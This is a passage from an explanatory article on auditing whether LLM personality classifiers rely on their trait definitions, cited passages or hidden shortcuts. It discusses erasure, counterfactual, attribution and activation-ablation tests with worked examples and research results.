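The prompts' meaning did have some effect in those experiments. Every model did worse with at least one kind of misleading prompt. T0++, which had trained on the most tasks with written instructions, performed significantly differently across all the kinds of prompt when it had no examples to learn from.

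Newer studies have moved definitions between labels to test directly whether a model follows the name or the description. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this with three collections of political texts. They gave every definition the name of a different category, so the definition of a rally might appear under the name "march". A model that follows the definitions should then label a rally as a "march".

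| Texts | Model | Followed the new definition (%) | Kept the original label (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| US protests | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5 | 57.0 | 18.5 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | Mistral-7B | 12.9 | 20.9 | 66.2 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5 | 45.0 | 30.5 |
| Party manifestos | Mistral-7B | 3.2 | 30.3 | 66.5 |
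| Party manifestos | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |

The Mistral figures are averages over ten rearrangements of 1,000 texts. The Llama figures are less certain because they come from one rearrangement of 200 texts. On every collection, both models kept the original label more often than they followed the new definition. On the reports from Pakistan, Mistral usually gave a label that matched neither (last column), so the conflict disrupted its answers without making it follow the definitions. An auditor who counted only failures to follow the definition would miss this disruption.

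After Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and a small Llama model on texts with the usual labels, both models kept the original label more often when given new definitions, by 5 to 29 percentage points across the three collections. Only one of the six combinations of model and collection showed a reliable increase in following the new definitions, of two points. Accuracy on the unchanged task rose in every combination. Fine-tuning may likewise make a personality classifier more accurate while making it rely less on its trait descriptions.

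Labelled examples in the prompt can also outweigh a definition. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition but kept the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 against the new definitions was between 0.02 and 0.03. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when they relabelled the examples to match. If the nurse's prompt includes sample texts with ratings, the auditor should run the variants with and without those samples.

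Definitions can still help models classify text. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on classifying what one political actor did to another. Macro-F1 was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases added. When placeholders such as "LABEL_1" replaced the names, the models still reached an F1 of 0.566 with short definitions, compared with 0.152 with only labelled examples. This is good evidence that the models followed the definitions, though some of the definitions still mentioned the original names.

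Swapping the names between definitions lowered F1 to between 0.06 and 0.19. But the instructions and some definitions still used the old names in their old sense. He and colleagues point out that the low scores could therefore come from the influence of familiar names, the contradictory prompts, or both.

In the same study, reversing the order of the definitions in the longest prompt changed 21.2 per cent of the answers but had little effect on accuracy (0.619 before and 0.625 after). Comparing accuracy alone would have hidden the changed answers. Without a noise floor, an auditor who swapped the definitions and saw a fifth of the answers change might have attributed this to the definitions' meaning, although reordering alone can change that many.

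The strongest evidence that models do respond to a changed definition comes from labeling toxic comments. Casanova and colleagues replaced each data set's definition with one from another data set. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, led models to label too few comments as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points. The broadest definition led them to label too many, by 9 to 13 points. Following a changed definition may be easier than following a moved label, because the model only has to be stricter or more lenient about a familiar idea. Trait descriptions could work the same way, so a demanding description of conscientiousness might lower everyone's rating.

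The models' stated confidence averaged between 85 and 91 per cent whether the definition was right or wrong. So a high probability for the nurse is not evidence that the classifier has the right description, or that it uses a description at all.

A prompt can improve a model's explanations without improving its decisions. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on hate speech, adding definitions and worked examples raised the similarity between its explanations and human ones from 0.05 to 0.31, but its score for the decisions fell from 0.33 to 0.30. If a rationale repeats "organized, responsible, diligent", the model may simply have copied the words from the prompt.

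Most of these results come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, tested on political texts or offensive comments. Larger and newer models may follow definitions better, so an auditor needs to test the particular classifier in use.

### Short and long prompts for the Big Five

Di Cursi and colleagues compared a short prompt that named the personality trait with a longer one that described it. They ran the short prompt on five LLMs, three text collections and five traits, for a total of 75 experiments. They ran the longer prompt on only the four open models, for 60 experiments, leaving out GPT-4 to save time and money. They ran the open models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from the output.

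Six of the 75 experiments with the short prompt (8 per cent) reached an F1 of at least 0.5 on both "high" and "low", compared with seven of the 60 with the longer one (12 per cent). Both rates are low, and the difference is small. Mistral produced the best balanced result with the longer prompt, on agreeableness in the Facebook posts, with an F1 of about 0.6 for each label. With the short prompt, the same model had mostly answered "low".

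The longer prompt nearly eliminated unusable answers overall, but it increased them for Llama 3.1 with the Reddit texts. For conscientiousness, Llama's unusable answers rose from 63 to 313 out of 14,221.

This comparison measures the effect of adopting a richer prompt, but it is not a description-swap test, because other parts of the prompt also changed. The short prompt asked for a judgement of the text's content and "not the person". The longer one told the model to act as an expert in personality prediction and asked whether the text's style, including its tone and emotional framing, reflected the trait. Any of these changes could have affected the answers.

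An auditor could test cleanly whether the models use the trait description by keeping the longer prompt's instructions and the name "conscientiousness" but replacing the overview, facet statements and adjectives with those for extraversion. The longer prompt had made the models answer "high" more often. If the extraversion material produced the same increase on the same texts, the increase would come from the form of the prompt, such as its one-sided list of reasons to answer "high". If the answers instead followed the writers' extraversion, the models would be using the content.

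### Removing a trait direction from the activations

An auditor with access to a model's activations can also look for the description's effect there. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction that corresponds to a trait.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, derive such directions from contrasting prompts, one telling the model to show the trait and another telling it to avoid showing it. They average the activations under each prompt and subtract one average from the other. Then they measure how far along this direction the activations fall under a neutral prompt. For example, the model's answers might score 20 out of 100 for organization when it avoids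 the trait and 90 when it shows it. If the activations under the neutral prompt fall halfway between, the estimate is 55.

That 55 describes how organized the LLM's own persona sounds, not how organized the nurse is. A model can write carelessly and still judge her to be careful, so an audit of the classifier has to use a direction taken from the task of judging an author.

The procedure of Ma and colleagues can be adapted as follows:

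1. Take a set of texts and run each through the classifier twice, once with the description of high conscientiousness and once with the description of low conscientiousness. Keep the trait's name and the rest of the prompt the same.
2. At a chosen layer, average the activations for each description. Call the averages a_high and a_low.
3. Compute the direction u = (a_high − a_low) / ‖a_high − a_low‖, where the bars mean the length of the difference. This gives u a length of 1.
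4. Run new texts with the original prompt. Replace each activation h at that layer with h − (h · u)u, which removes the part of h that lies along u, and record the new probability.

If all the texts in the first step come from careful writers, the high description will always be paired with "yes" and the low one with "no". The direction may then represent the upcoming answer, and removing it would change the output whatever the description meant. Using equal numbers of careful and careless writers reduces this problem, because each description is paired with "yes" about as often as with "no".

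Random directions serve as the control, since any disturbance of the activations might change the probability. Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the component the auditor removed along u is a fairer control than removing an activation's component along a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction contains on average only 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Directions derived in the same way from unrelated pairs of descriptions, such as hot and cold weather, would be a useful additional control.

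Suppose removing u lowers the nurse's probability from 0.82 to 0.60, while a hundred random changes of the same size leave it between 0.79 and 0.84. Something along u then contributes to her rating. To test whether it is specific to conscientiousness, the auditor should check whether removing u also changes ratings of extraversion, which should move little if it is. If the probability stays at 0.82, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information in other directions or add it again in later layers.

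## Testing whether the cited passages drive the prediction

The tests so far changed the trait description and kept the nurse's five sentences. An erasure test keeps the description unchanged and removes the passages that the rationale cites.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Let x be the text, r the cited evidence, and p the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. Then

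comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction's probability falls when the auditor removes the cited evidence, so a large value supports the rationale. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when the auditor keeps only the cited evidence, so a small value supports the rationale, although the name suggests that a larger value is better.

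Suppose a short version of the nurse's rationale quotes a single sentence, "Before every handover I check the drug chart twice." The classifier returns 0.74 when that sentence is removed and 0.58 when that sentence is the only input. Comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08, and sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24.

Both numbers need a baseline. Removing one of the other four sentences, which are of roughly similar length, lowers the probability by 0.03 on average, so the quoted sentence matters more than a typical one. But the effects vary widely. The probability falls by 0.11 without the sentence about her job, by 0.04 without the lists and by 0.01 without the garden, and it rises by 0.04 without the forgotten birthday. The quoted sentence raised the rating, but less than the sentence about her job did.

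The natural baseline for sufficiency is the classifier's output for an empty text. If that output is 0.50, the whole text adds 0.32 and the quoted sentence alone adds 0.08, a quarter of the total. If it were 0.58, sufficiency would still be 0.24, but the sentence alone would add nothing.

The two measures are most useful together.

| Fall without the evidence | Fall with only the evidence | Likely meaning |
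|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The prediction depends on the evidence and needs little else |
| Small | Small | The evidence is enough, but other passages can replace it |
| Large | Large | The evidence matters in combination with other passages |
| Small | Large | The evidence contributes little |

The nurse's result is closest to the last row. An auditor who measured only comprehensiveness could not distinguish that row from the second, where the rationale cites good evidence that the text repeats elsewhere.

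*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a faithfulness test must re-score the same quantity that the explanation is about. If the rationale explains the 0.82, checking only the label would miss a drop to 0.74, because the label would still be "high".

For systems that return only text, without a probability, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how similar each new output is to the original. It takes the similarity when the prompt contains only the selected sentences and subtracts the similarity when the prompt contains everything else. The same subtraction with the nurse's probabilities gives 0.58 − 0.74 = −0.16, so the other four sentences together support "high" better than the quoted one does. This is expected when one sentence is compared with four. The measure favours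 rationales that cite more text, so it is fair only for comparing rationales of similar length.

### PsyTEx: rating essays without the relevant passages

Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *PsyTEx*, ran an erasure test on personality ratings by five LLMs: GPT-4o and the smaller open models Llama 3, Mistral, OpenChat and Phi-3. It has four steps:

1. The model lists the ways in which a trait shows in writing. Llama 3's criteria for conscientiousness included planning, punctuality and attention to detail.
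2. The model receives a text and the criteria, without the name of the trait. It quotes every passage that meets a criterion and explains why.
3. The researchers delete the quoted passages.
4. The model rates the whole text and the shortened text in separate runs, with the same prompt.

The texts came from Essays and from Sample14, a collection of over 3,400 texts by 1,126 people. Sample14 has scores for the Big Five and for three traits known as the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

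The table shows GPT-4o's results on Essays, with the whole text first and the shortened text second. Recall of "high" is the share of people labelled "high" whom the model also rates "high". The last column is calculated from the recalls, assuming the two labels are equally common, which is nearly true of Essays.

| Trait | Accuracy | Recall of "high" | Recall of "low" | Share rated "high" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
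| Openness | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.89 → 0.46 | 0.20 → 0.75 | 85 → 36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 → 0.54 | 0.71 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.93 | 61 → 11 |
| Extraversion | 0.59 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.82 | 59 → 24 |
| Agreeableness | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.41 → 0.65 | 67 → 43 |
| Neuroticism | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.12 → 0.31 | 91 → 76 |

For openness, deleting the passages must have changed GPT-4o's rating from "high" to "low" on at least 49 of every 100 essays, even though average accuracy was 0.57 both before and after the deletions. Accuracy on openness rose slightly because GPT-4o had initially rated too many people "high". Among 200 essays, 100 with each label, the deletions would produce 55 more correct ratings of "low" and 43 fewer correct ratings of "high", a net gain of 12 correct ratings, or 6 percentage points.

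An erasure test should therefore compare the model's new outputs with its old ones. Accuracy compares each set of outputs with the true labels instead, so new mistakes and new corrections cancel out. The ERASER formulas don't use the true label.

The error on numerical scores has the same weakness. On Sample14, GPT-4o's typical error for openness (the root mean squared error, on a scale from 1 to 5) grew from 0.84 to 1.34 without the tagged passages, while Mistral's error for Machiavellianism shrank from 1.59 to 1.18. The passages mattered in both cases, but the change in error doesn't reveal whether the ratings went up or down.

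### What PsyTEx can and can't establish

Bhandarkar and colleagues expected that a model relying on the tagged passages would rate nearly everyone "low" when those passages were removed. They note that only the ratings from GPT-4o and OpenChat moved in the expected direction on at least three of the five traits. They conclude that whether relevant text is present has little effect on the ratings, and that the models have difficulty applying their knowledge of personality.

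That conclusion fits Llama 3, whose recalls changed by at most 0.17 and in no consistent direction. Llama 3 still quoted passages that met its criteria, and a separate classifier could usually distinguish the passages each model tagged from the remaining sentences (average macro-F1 with BERT was 0.78). A model can evidently find the relevant passages but make little use of them in its ratings.

The conclusion doesn't fit GPT-4o, whose ratings were not much better than chance but depended heavily on what the researchers removed. Poor accuracy is a reason to distrust the ratings, but it isn't evidence that the passages had no influence on them.

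When the tagged passages were removed, Mistral's recall of "high" for openness rose from 0.57 to 0.86 and its recall of "low" fell from 0.50 to 0.21. The passages had a large influence, but on balance they had pushed predictions away from "high". One possible reason is that the models sometimes tagged a passage as evidence for one level of a trait when it supported the other. In one case, ChatGPT quoted a writer who felt deeply for a grieving father as evidence of "lack of empathy". Bhandarkar and colleagues kept such passages because they still bear on the trait, but this makes it less certain which way predictions should change when the passages are removed.

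PsyTEx also doesn't show why GPT-4o's ratings fell, because it compares the shortened texts only with the whole texts, not with texts missing the same amount of other material. GPT-4o rated fewer people "high" on each of the five traits, which could happen if it treats any short or patchy essay as lacking evidence. The researchers could check this by deleting random sentences of the same total length, or passages tagged for another trait. If GPT-4o relies on the evidence for openness, deleting that evidence should lower its openness ratings more than deleting the evidence for extraversion does.

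The tagged passages may also differ from the ones a rationale would cite. The rating prompt asked for a justification of each rating, while the tagging was a separate step with its own prompt. To test the justification itself, an auditor would delete the passages it mentions.

The ratings were also unstable. Bhandarkar and colleagues took 100 texts from each collection and varied the procedure for the four open models. They reordered the traits or the criteria, added definitions of the traits, and merged the criteria from all the models into one list. These changes altered nearly 20 to 40 per cent of decisions, with no consistent gain in performance. On Essays, listing the traits in a different order changed about 39 per cent of the "high" and "low" decisions. Some of this may be due to chance, because the models' settings made their output partly random. Running the same prompt twice would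 show how much of the change was due to that randomness.

For these open models, a changed rating after a deletion is therefore weak evidence about any single essay, since the change is often within the noise floor. Instability is a less convincing explanation of GPT-4o's results. The researchers left GPT-4o out of this test to save money, so its instability is unknown. But random changes in its ratings would move the share of people rated "high" towards 50 per cent, and for conscientiousness that share fell from 61 per cent to 11.

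### Integrated gradients

To run an erasure test, an auditor must know which passages to remove. If the system gives no rationale, or the auditor wants something to compare the rationale with, an attribution method can score each word by its contribution to the prediction.

Many attribution methods use the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. It can mislead when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole rise. Similarly, a classifier might need only a little evidence of care to reach its highest score, and the gradient would then attribute none of that score to the nurse's drug chart.

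Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline that contains no information and moves in a straight line to the actual input, collecting gradients on the way. For text, the baseline replaces the numbers in each word's embedding with zeros. For input number i, the attribution is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where F is the model's output, x the actual input, x′ the baseline, and α the position along the line from 0 to 1. In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line. It then adds up the results for all the numbers that represent a word.

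The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. A developer can use it to check whether the program used enough points, but it is unrelated to whether a rationale has left out an important reason.

Suppose a very simple classifier adds 0.9 for the drug chart and 0.9 for the lists, subtracts 0.3 for the forgotten birthday, and converts the total, z, into a probability with 1/(1 + e^−z). The baseline gives z = 0 and a probability of 0.50, and the nurse's text gives z = 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. All three features grow at the same rate along the line from the baseline to the text, so integrated gradients divides the 0.32 increase in proportion to their points: 0.19 for the drug chart, 0.19 for the lists and −0.06 for the birthday. Deleting the drug chart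 alone would lower the probability by 0.17, to 0.65, so the two methods give different numbers even for a classifier this simple.

Other ways of dividing the credit are defensible. Suppose a classifier's output is the smaller of two scores, 1 for reliability and 3 for neatness, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to reliability, because reliability is the smaller score at every point on the line after the baseline. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the two scores could be added, gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

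They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that meets a few reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves corrected versions with different requirements. These proofs show which rules the method follows, but a developer still has to choose the baseline.

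Integrated gradients doesn't describe how words interact, so it can't show that "never" reverses the meaning of "check". Its attributions also add up to the change in the model's output by design, so their sum isn't evidence that they are faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, lists checking this sum as one of several non-equivalent ways to measure faithfulness. The auditor should also delete the highest-scoring words and measure how the prediction changes.

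### Type names in forum posts

In *Text speaks louder*, Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) used integrated gradients to study what personality classifiers respond to. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on Essays and reached accuracies between 0.59 and 0.64. They then identified the words with the highest attributions, read the texts containing them, and compared the content with questionnaire items.

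Many of the words fit the traits. "Sorority" scored high for extraversion, and "work", "homework" and "assignment" scored high for conscientiousness. One of the texts chosen to illustrate high conscientiousness describes the pleasure of making to-do lists, like the nurse's lists on the fridge. Some surprising words made sense in context. "Hate", for instance, scored high for agreeableness, partly because one writer hated it when their parents had to pay for things. Other words, such as "college" and "class" for openness, may reflect the writers being students more than their openness.

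Saeteros and colleagues conclude that the influential words mostly agree with personality theory, least clearly for conscientiousness, but acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They also examined only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which favours their conclusion. For example, if "ward" raises everyone's rating, the problem will be obvious only in texts by careless nurses, which the classifier is more likely to mislabel. Saeteros and colleagues also judged the words from Essays by reading, without deleting them to see whether the predictions changed.

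Their work on the MBTI forum posts included a stronger test. Because members often mention their own types, the researchers replaced type names such as "INFP" and related terms, which made up 1.6 per cent of all words, with a symbol for an unknown word. In a control version, they replaced the same proportion of words, chosen at random, with the same symbol. They trained a classifier on each version and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance.

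| Choice | Original posts | Random words masked | Type names masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion/extraversion | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.596 |
| Intuition/sensing | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.565 |
| Feeling/thinking | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.744 |
| Judging/perceiving | 0.743 | 0.731 | 0.600 |

Masking the type names removed more than half of the classifiers' advantage over chance for every choice except feeling versus thinking, and almost three-quarters for intuition versus sensing. Masking random words had little effect, so much of the classifiers' apparent skill came from people naming their own type.

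The remaining skill may be inflated too. Extraverts' posts contained the unknown-word symbol more often than introverts' posts did, so its frequency was itself a clue. Some jargon also survived the masking, including "7w6", a label from the Enneagram, another popular personality theory. In an erasure test, the model may likewise respond to a visible placeholder, which can reveal that something is missing.

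The researchers trained a new classifier for each version, so these results show what the type names add to the data, but not how much a particular prediction depended on a type name. To test that, an auditor would mask the name in one post and rerun the original classifier.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are easy to display as a heat map, but the map shows only part of the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a word can also influence the output through other routes in the network.

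DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME as ways of scoring words. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. They deleted the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the falls in probability. The table gives their results for a classifier of film reviews. Agreement measures how well the scores match the passages people marked.

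| Scores from | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Of the three methods, attention agreed best with people, but deleting its top words had the least effect. On FEVER, a dataset for checking factual claims, deleting attention's top words lowered the probability by 0.037, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.034. Part of LIME's advantage comes from its method, which also removes words and observes the output. Still, a heat map of attention over the nurse's text should not count as evidence that the drug chart mattered until an erasure test supports it.

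### When the shortened text is unlike the training data

The main objection to erasure tests is that deleting a passage may leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data. The label's predicted probability might then fall because the input is strange, not because the missing passage was evidence for the label.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a careful version of this objection. They accept that the deletion caused the change in output, but question what the change reveals about the model. Suppose a developer trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then tests a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in that training, so the output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training.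 The measured importance would therefore not reflect what the model learned from its data, which is what people expect it to reflect.

How much this matters for the nurse depends on what the auditor removes. Removing the drug chart sentence leaves four ordinary sentences, but removing only "check" and "twice" leaves "Before every handover I the drug chart", which nobody would write. Measuring sufficiency is riskier because it keeps only the drug chart sentence, which is nine words long. A classifier fine-tuned on Essays, where the average text has more than 700 words, was not trained on anything so short. A general LLM was trained on texts of many lengths, so deleting whole sentences is probably less of a problem for it.

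The simplest remedy is a random control, like the 0.03 for the nurse's other sentences. If any gap in the text disrupts the prediction, random deletions of the same size should lower the probability too, and only the difference between the two drops supports the rationale. The control has to match the kind of deletion as well as its length, since deleting nine scattered words disrupts the text more than deleting one whole sentence.

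Hase and colleagues used a more demanding comparison. They tested each explanation method against the best of many random selections of words, with the same computing budget for both. Only their own new search procedure consistently beat this random search across six datasets. The methods that did not included LIME and integrated gradients. So the passages a rationale cites may matter more than average without being the ones that matter most.

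Another remedy is to rewrite the passage instead of deleting it. The auditor could replace the drug chart sentence with "Before every handover I talk to the colleague on the next shift." This keeps the length, grammar and hospital setting but removes the double check. If the classifier returns 0.75, close to the 0.74 after deletion, the gap left by deletion probably did not cause the fall. If it returns 0.81, the double check hardly mattered, and the earlier fall came from losing the sentence or its hospital vocabulary. Since any replacement adds its own content, the auditor should write several and average the results.

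An LLM can produce such edits itself. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), the model either erases the words it identifies as important or makes a small edit that is supposed to change its answer. The researchers then give the edited text back to the model and check whether the prediction changes. This is quick, but an auditor should read the edits, because a model asked to remove signs of carefulness might also remove the mention of a job.

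The most thorough remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5 to 50 per cent of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much less erratic on texts with gaps. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, took half of the texts in each training batch and masked anything from 0 to 100 per cent of each one. Before using the resulting model to measure faithfulness, they checked statistically whether its internal values for the masked test texts resembled those for masked texts it was prepared for. Such a check can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is familiar.

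Their test then masks the most important words in steps, recalculating the importance of the remaining words each time, because the lists may become the main evidence of care once the drug chart is masked. The explanation counts as faithful only if masking these words lowers the model's performance more than masking random words does.

Masked training makes it unnecessary to retrain the model after removing words, so the test applies to the model in use. This helps an outside auditor only if the developer used masked training from the start. Retraining the nurse's classifier with masking would produce a new version, which could have different reasons for its ratings than the version that returned 0.82.

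*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and training has prepared the model for those changes. By this standard, deleting passages from an ordinary classifier's input can't establish faithfulness. That seems too strict for an audit of a classifier already in use, at least when the deletion leaves a normal text. Another nurse might well write the same four sentences without mentioning a drug chart, and the classifier would rate her at 0.74.

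## Finding influences that the explanation leaves out

In an erasure test, the auditor removes the passages that the rationale cites. The rationale doesn't identify the influences it leaves out, so the auditor has to think of each one, such as the nurse's job, her age or the length of her text, before testing whether the classifier relies on it. Some influences, like a formal style, run through every sentence, so there is no single passage to delete.

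### Likely shortcuts in personality data

Good features to start with are those that are easy to detect in text and may correlate with the trait labels in the training data.

| Possible shortcut | How it can become linked to a trait label | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women and men differ slightly in average scores and in how they write | Add a first name or a statement of gender |
| Age | Average scores change with age, and so does vocabulary | State an age, or change slang and formality |
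| Occupation | People choose jobs that suit them | Change the job and the details that depend on it |
| Topic | People with similar traits gather in the same forums | Move the same behaviour to another setting |
| Text length | Careful people may write more when a researcher asks for a text | Add or remove neutral sentences |
| Genre | Collections differ both in the kind of text and in the share of "high" labels | Rewrite the text as a letter, post or diary entry |

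Gender and age are the first influences to check because the PANDORA experiments showed that they are much easier to predict from text than traits are. The traits differed only a little by gender. *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) reported average percentiles for agreeableness of 44 for women and 39 for men, and for conscientiousness of 43 for women and 42 for men. Gender alone would therefore be a poor predictor of these scores, but a classifier that detects it easily can still use it to gain some accuracy.

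The signs of gender and personality also overlap. Gjurković and colleagues examined the people whose gender their classifier got wrong. Of the women it misclassified as men, 64 per cent preferred "thinking" to "feeling" on the MBTI, compared with 47 per cent of the women it classified correctly. Of the men it misclassified as women, only 29 per cent preferred "thinking", compared with 61 per cent of the men it classified correctly. Gjurković later described the reverse error, in which a model can mistake signs of age or gender for signs of personality. For example, it may infer low conscientiousness from young people's slang and short sentences, or agreeableness or neuroticism from women's emotional vocabulary.

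Genre can have the same effect when developers combine collections. *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) collected posts in which 226 graduate students introduced themselves to an online class. With the threshold at the midpoint of the questionnaire scale, 84 per cent of these students counted as "high" on conscientiousness, compared with 51 per cent of the writers in Essays. A classifier trained on both collections could improve its accuracy just by learning to recognize a class introduction.

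### When ratings differ between groups

An auditor can look for a shortcut by comparing a system's average ratings of two groups with the groups' own scores. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, made this comparison with 1,000 Facebook users. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each user from their last 200 posts, and their ratings had average correlations of 0.27 and 0.31 with self-reports.

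In the self-reports, women scored significantly higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. The models rated women significantly higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, but their neuroticism ratings did not differ significantly between women and men. Measured in standard deviations, the gender gap in agreeableness was about six times as large in the models' ratings as in the self-reports. The models also rated older users as more agreeable than younger ones, although the self-reports showed no such difference.

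The correlations within each gender did not differ significantly, so the models ranked women against other women about as well as they ranked men against other men. That is reassuring for a researcher who compares people within one gender, but not for one who applies a single threshold to everyone. Suppose a model adds 0.2 points to every woman's conscientiousness score, and 3.5 counts as "high". A man and a woman whose texts would otherwise both earn 3.4 get 3.4 and 3.6, so only the woman is labelled "high". A rationale that cites only her lists leaves out the 0.2 points added for her gender, which changed her label.

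These gaps still don't prove that gender influenced the ratings. Women may have written more posts that express warmth, and the models may have responded to the warmth. To separate the two, the auditor has to change the gender while keeping the posts the same. An early experiment in *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (2023) did this by adding the writer's gender or age to the prompt. With gender added, ChatGPT rated more women high and more men low on openness. Its accuracy fell somewhat when gender was added, and fell further when age was added instead.

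Most texts don't state the writer's gender or age, so a model has to infer them and may be wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal and cautious answer. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults in 90 per cent of trials, while Claude Fable 5 attributed it correctly in 33 of 36. With only three texts, the experiment can't show how common the mistake is. But if a personality classifier links formal writing with older age, and older age with conscientiousness, it will rate a teenager who writes formally as more conscientious. Comparing ratings by the writers' actual ages could miss this influence entirely.

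### From nurse to bartender

To run a counterfactual test of the nurse's job, the auditor rewrites her first two sentences:

> I have been a bartender in a hotel for eleven years. Before every handover I check the till twice.

The lists, the birthday and the garden stay the same, but the classifier now returns 0.55 instead of 0.82. That drop of 0.27 is far above the noise floor of 0.02 and more than three times the 0.08 drop when the auditor deleted the drug chart sentence. Yet the rationale attributes the rating to the double check and the lists, which are both still there, and doesn't mention her work.

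Deleting the sentence about her job lowered the probability by only 0.11, because "handover" and "drug chart" still suggested a hospital. Replacing the job removes those clues too, which gives counterfactual tests an advantage over erasure tests when the text mentions the same fact in several places.

The auditor had to change the drug chart because few bartenders check one. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built this kind of adjustment into three collections of synthetic texts, one of them for screening CVs. They specified which concepts influence which others. When they changed one concept, the change carried through to everything that depended on it, and an LLM wrote the new text with the same background details. Comparing a model's predictions for the two texts therefore measures the concept's total effect, including effects that pass through the concepts that depend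 on it. To isolate the effect of the job title, the auditor would also need versions of both texts in which the worker checks something that either worker might check, such as the rota.

Toker and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models could track the influences built into the training data, while some general LLMs, including GPT-4o, responded very little to demographic concepts. They suggest that developers had trained those LLMs to avoid demographic bias. A personality classifier fine-tuned on labelled texts may therefore need closer checking for shortcuts than a prompted general LLM.

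Replacing "nurse" with "bartender" also changes associations with gender, alcohol and night work, so the auditor should try other occupations and vary gender separately. Changing "my husband" to "my wife" is a poor way to vary gender, since a woman could write either. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling a person's group and found that the choice of cue can change the conclusion. The auditor might therefore use a first name in one version and a direct statement of gender in another.

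Suppose the text states gender directly, and the classifier returns 0.83 for a female nurse, 0.81 for a male nurse, 0.56 for a female bartender and 0.54 for a male bartender. The job makes a difference of 0.27 for both genders, while gender makes a difference of 0.02, which is no more than the noise floor. Before drawing conclusions about the classifier in general, the auditor should make the same changes in a few hundred other texts and report how much the effect varies.

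### LEX-EC: masking the content

Counterfactual tests require a specific guess about what the explanation leaves out, such as "occupation". Harbison and Goel's method, LEX-EC, removes most of the possible topical and demographic clues at once by replacing almost every content word with an underscore. It keeps punctuation, emoji, function words (such as "I", "the" and "before"), and words from published lists of emotional and cognitive vocabulary. It also removes numbers, because they may reveal an age. In one essay, "I'm living my life the way I want to" became "I'm _ my _ the _ I _ to."

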